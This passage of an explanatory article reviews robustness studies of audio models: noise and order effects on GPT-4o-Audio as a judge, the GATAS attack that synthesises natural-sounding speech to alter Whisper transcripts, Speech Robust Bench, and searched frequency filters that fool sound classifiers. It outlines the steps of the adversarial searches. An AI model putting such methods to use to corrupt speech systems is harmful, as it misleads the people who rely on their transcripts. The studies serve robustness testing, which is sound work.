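Even so, chance is unlikely to explain figures as high as 85% and 93%, and GPT-4o-Audio evidently still understood much of the speech. The task probably helped, because a judge can often tell which of two long answers is better despite missing some words, while every missed word shows up in a transcript. The result also doesn't cover emotion or tone of voice.

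In another test, the researchers added no noise and presented each pair of recordings in both orders. The order should not affect which recording a model judges to be better. GPT-4o-Audio was consistent on 89.8% of the pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 87.4% and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash on 76.6%. Swapping the order of two clean recordings was about as disruptive for GPT-4o-Audio as heavy noise.

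The model did much worse when asked which of two recordings had the faster speaker. In 49.2% of cases, it named the second recording in both orders. One of the two answers must be wrong in each of these cases, so its average error rate over the two orders was at least 24.6%. Using the labels, Manakul and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.9%, or an error rate of 53.1%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

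These are results for particular models from 2024 and 2025. A tester who uses a newer one should repeat both tests.

### Generated speech that changes the transcript

For speech recognition, Wilbrand Peña and colleagues didn't alter recordings. They used a speech synthesiser to create new versions of 100 English sentences, and tested the smallest version of Whisper on them. Their software, GATAS, works on the numbers with which the synthesiser represents each *phoneme*, a basic speech sound such as the "p" in "pound":

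1. It mixes random noise into the numbers for each phoneme, with a separate weight for each.
2. The synthesiser turns the result into speech, and Whisper transcribes it.
3. GATAS scores the version on how many of the original content words survive in the transcript and how close the audio is to the original.
4. It keeps the best versions, varies their weights and repeats the process, for up to 10,000 versions of a sentence.

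The search stops early once at least half of the content words are missing from the transcript and the estimated audio quality is still fair to good. But an attack counts as successful if the transcript changes at all, and GATAS achieved this on 98% of the sentences. The researchers compared it with three other methods, including one that mixes noise directly into the waveform and another, PGD, that uses Whisper's internal calculations to find damaging noise. Ten listeners then rated ten clips from each method on a scale from 1 to 5.

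| Audio | Transcript changed | Technical quality | Coherence of what was said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| GATAS | 98% | 4.81 | 3.86 |
| PGD | 100% | 3.73 | 3.98 |
| SMACK (changes rhythm and intonation) | 100% | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| Noise mixed into the waveform | 99% | 1.24 | 1.33 |

The methods have nearly equal success rates but differ in their listener ratings. SMACK and waveform noise changed the transcript mostly by ruining the audio, and a person might not have understood those clips either. Listeners found the speech clear after GATAS or PGD had altered it.

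Listeners rated how coherent the speech was, but their ratings don't show whether the correct transcript stayed the same, because a coherent clip can contain the wrong word. GATAS changes the phonemes themselves, so it can turn one word into another. When Whisper wrote "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs" instead of "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs", it may have made a mistake, or the synthesiser may have produced something close to "town". Asking the listeners to write down what they heard would have shown whether the words had changed.

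The 98% also depends on the amount of searching. GATAS tried an average of 5,067 versions per sentence. If each version had an independent chance of only 0.1% of changing the transcript, the chance of at least one change in that many attempts would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁶⁷ ≈ 99.4%.

A directed search relies even less on chance. The study therefore shows that almost every sentence can be altered in a natural-sounding way that makes the model fail, provided the words really stayed the same.

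### Word errors under many distortions

*Speech Robust Bench* (2024) measures accuracy instead of counting changed transcripts. It covers 114 scenarios, including noise, echo, accents, dinner parties and deliberate attacks. For each scenario it computes

word error degradation = word error rate in the scenario − word error rate on clean speech.

Both rates compare the model's transcript with a correct one. To average over scenarios, the benchmark divides each degradation by an estimate of how much the audio quality has fallen, so errors on mildly distorted speech count for more. The results are scores rather than percentages, and lower is better.

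| Model | Word error rate, clean speech | White noise | Echo and rooms | Distant microphone at gatherings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 2.9 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B (Nvidia) | 5.9% | 1.6 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Canary 1B (Nvidia) | 6.0% | 2.7 | 15.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 26.0 | 37.3 | 77.3 | 42.4 |

Whisper had the best average across the altered inputs, although Nvidia's Parakeet and Canary made fewer errors on clean speech. At the time, Canary ranked first on a public speech recognition leaderboard and Whisper ranked tenth. Whisper's lead came mainly from echo, room acoustics and special effects such as changes of speed and pitch. Parakeet and Canary did slightly better in white noise.

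The figures for gatherings compare people chatting at dinner parties and meetings with people reading audiobooks aloud, so the speakers and their words differ as well as the acoustics. Whisper scored 34.9 even with microphones close to the speakers, which suggests that casual conversation was a large part of the problem. A tester could not compute a changed-output rate here, because there is no clean version of the same conversation.

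Word error rates also have no upper limit. On accented Spanish, Canary's rate rose by 205 percentage points. Wrong and missing words can add up to at most 100%, so the model must have inserted more extra words than the speakers had said. A few transcripts full of invented text could cause much of that increase. Counting changed transcripts would make each of these a single failure, however long it was.

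In the benchmark, larger versions of Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 were more robust than smaller ones, but larger versions of HuBERT were not. The amount of training data made only a minor difference to robustness.

### Filters chosen to do the most damage

*Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers of everyday sounds, spoken commands and musical instruments. The researchers altered each spectrogram with a filter that multiplies every frequency band by its own factor. Each factor stays the same for the whole recording, much as a microphone might always weaken the same frequencies. The tester chooses a value ε, and all factors lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the spectrogram holds power, ε = 0.5 lets each band lose up to 3 dB or gain up to 1.8 dB.

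The search starts with every factor at 1. At each step it uses the model's internal calculations to find out whether raising or lowering a band would increase the model's error. If L is the error and x_ij the value in band i at moment j, it updates the factor h_i to

h_i + α · sign(∂L/∂x_i1 + ∂L/∂x_i2 + …),

where α is the step size, and cuts the result off at the limits. It stops when the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

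Dettmer and colleagues tried this on CNN14 and on PaSST, a transformer, with five trained copies of each model for each task. Accuracy fell on all three tasks, even for small ε. They also ran a random search within the same limits, and the directed search did significantly more damage for every combination of model and task except CNN14 on instruments.

As with the adversarial frequency of Bastani and colleagues, one damaging filter is enough for a failure, so neither search measures how often an ordinary microphone would cause an error. Even if each of CNN14's 64 bands can only go up or down, there are about 18 billion billion possible filters, and a model could withstand nearly all of them and still fail in both searches.

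The right answer also becomes less clear as ε grows. At ε = 1, the search can set every factor to zero, which leaves silence. Dettmer and colleagues say the filters are hard to notice for small ε and provide audio examples, but they have not yet tested this with a panel of listeners. Their results for small ε are therefore more convincing.

Training on filtered examples made PaSST much more accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on unaltered sounds, but it took up to ten times as long. If the filter acts before the spectrogram's logarithm, subtracting each band's average over the recording would cancel the filter, just as it cancels a change in gain, and might be a faster defence. This would also remove information about the overall balance of frequencies, which a model may need to tell one instrument from another.

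*Speech Robust Bench* shows that a model's robustness ranking can depend on whether testers search for the alterations that cause the most errors. Whisper large-v2 was much more robust than wav2vec 2.0 large under ordinary distortions, but attacks tailored to each recording raised Whisper's word error rate by 53.6 percentage points and wav2vec's by 31.1.

### Which results can be compared

| Study | Task | What the main figure counts | How the alteration is chosen |
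|---|---|---|---|
| Derington and colleagues | emotion | unchanged labels, or scores that move by less than 0.05 | random or fixed |
| Manakul and colleagues | comparing spoken answers | unchanged verdicts | random noise at a fixed SNR |
| Wilbrand Peña and colleagues | transcription | sentences with a changed transcript | search |
| *Speech Robust Bench* | transcription | extra word errors, adjusted for audio quality | mostly random or fixed, with some searches |
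| Dettmer and colleagues | sounds, commands, instruments | right answers after the alteration | search |

Models can be compared when they are tested with the same recordings, alteration and comparison rule, which usually means within one study. For example, it is fair to say that hubert-b is more robust to the mobile phone alteration than CNN14. Even within the suite, arousal scores and emotion labels need separate treatment, because only the rule for scores allows small differences.

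The white noise results don't show whether hubert-L or GPT-4o-Audio is more robust, because the two models did different tasks. At 20 dB, hubert-L kept 86% of its emotion labels for short clips, where faint hiss may hide much of the evidence. GPT-4o-Audio was judging the content of long answers, and it kept between 73% and 93% of its verdicts at 1 dB, where the noise is about nine times as strong in amplitude relative to the speech. To compare them, a tester would have to give both models the same emotion task and the same noisy files.

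Model rankings also differ between tests. *Speech Robust Bench* describes wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models as severely lacking in robustness, but large versions of both rank near the top of the emotion suite. These results don't conflict, because the benchmark compares them with Whisper and Nvidia's models at transcription, while the suite compares them mostly with each other and with two weaker models at recognising emotion.

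Studies can still support each other on the direction of an effect. Many of CNN14's emotion scores changed when audEERING tilted the spectrum, and its accuracy on everyday sounds fell with filters that Dettmer and colleagues found by searching. Both results suggest that CNN14 is sensitive to the balance of frequencies, although the sizes of the two effects can't be compared.

Word error rates limit how much transcripts can differ, just as accuracy limits how many outputs can change. This is because changing one transcript directly into another never takes more edits than changing it into the correct text first and then into the other transcript. Suppose a recogniser has a word error rate of 8% on clean recordings and 12% on noisy copies. The clean and noisy transcripts must then differ by between 12 − 8 = 4% and 12 + 8 = 20% of the length of the correct text. This calculation needs plain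 word error rates for the same recordings, so it doesn't work with the benchmark's adjusted scores or its dinner-party recordings. It also gives a range for the number of changed words, not the number of changed transcripts.
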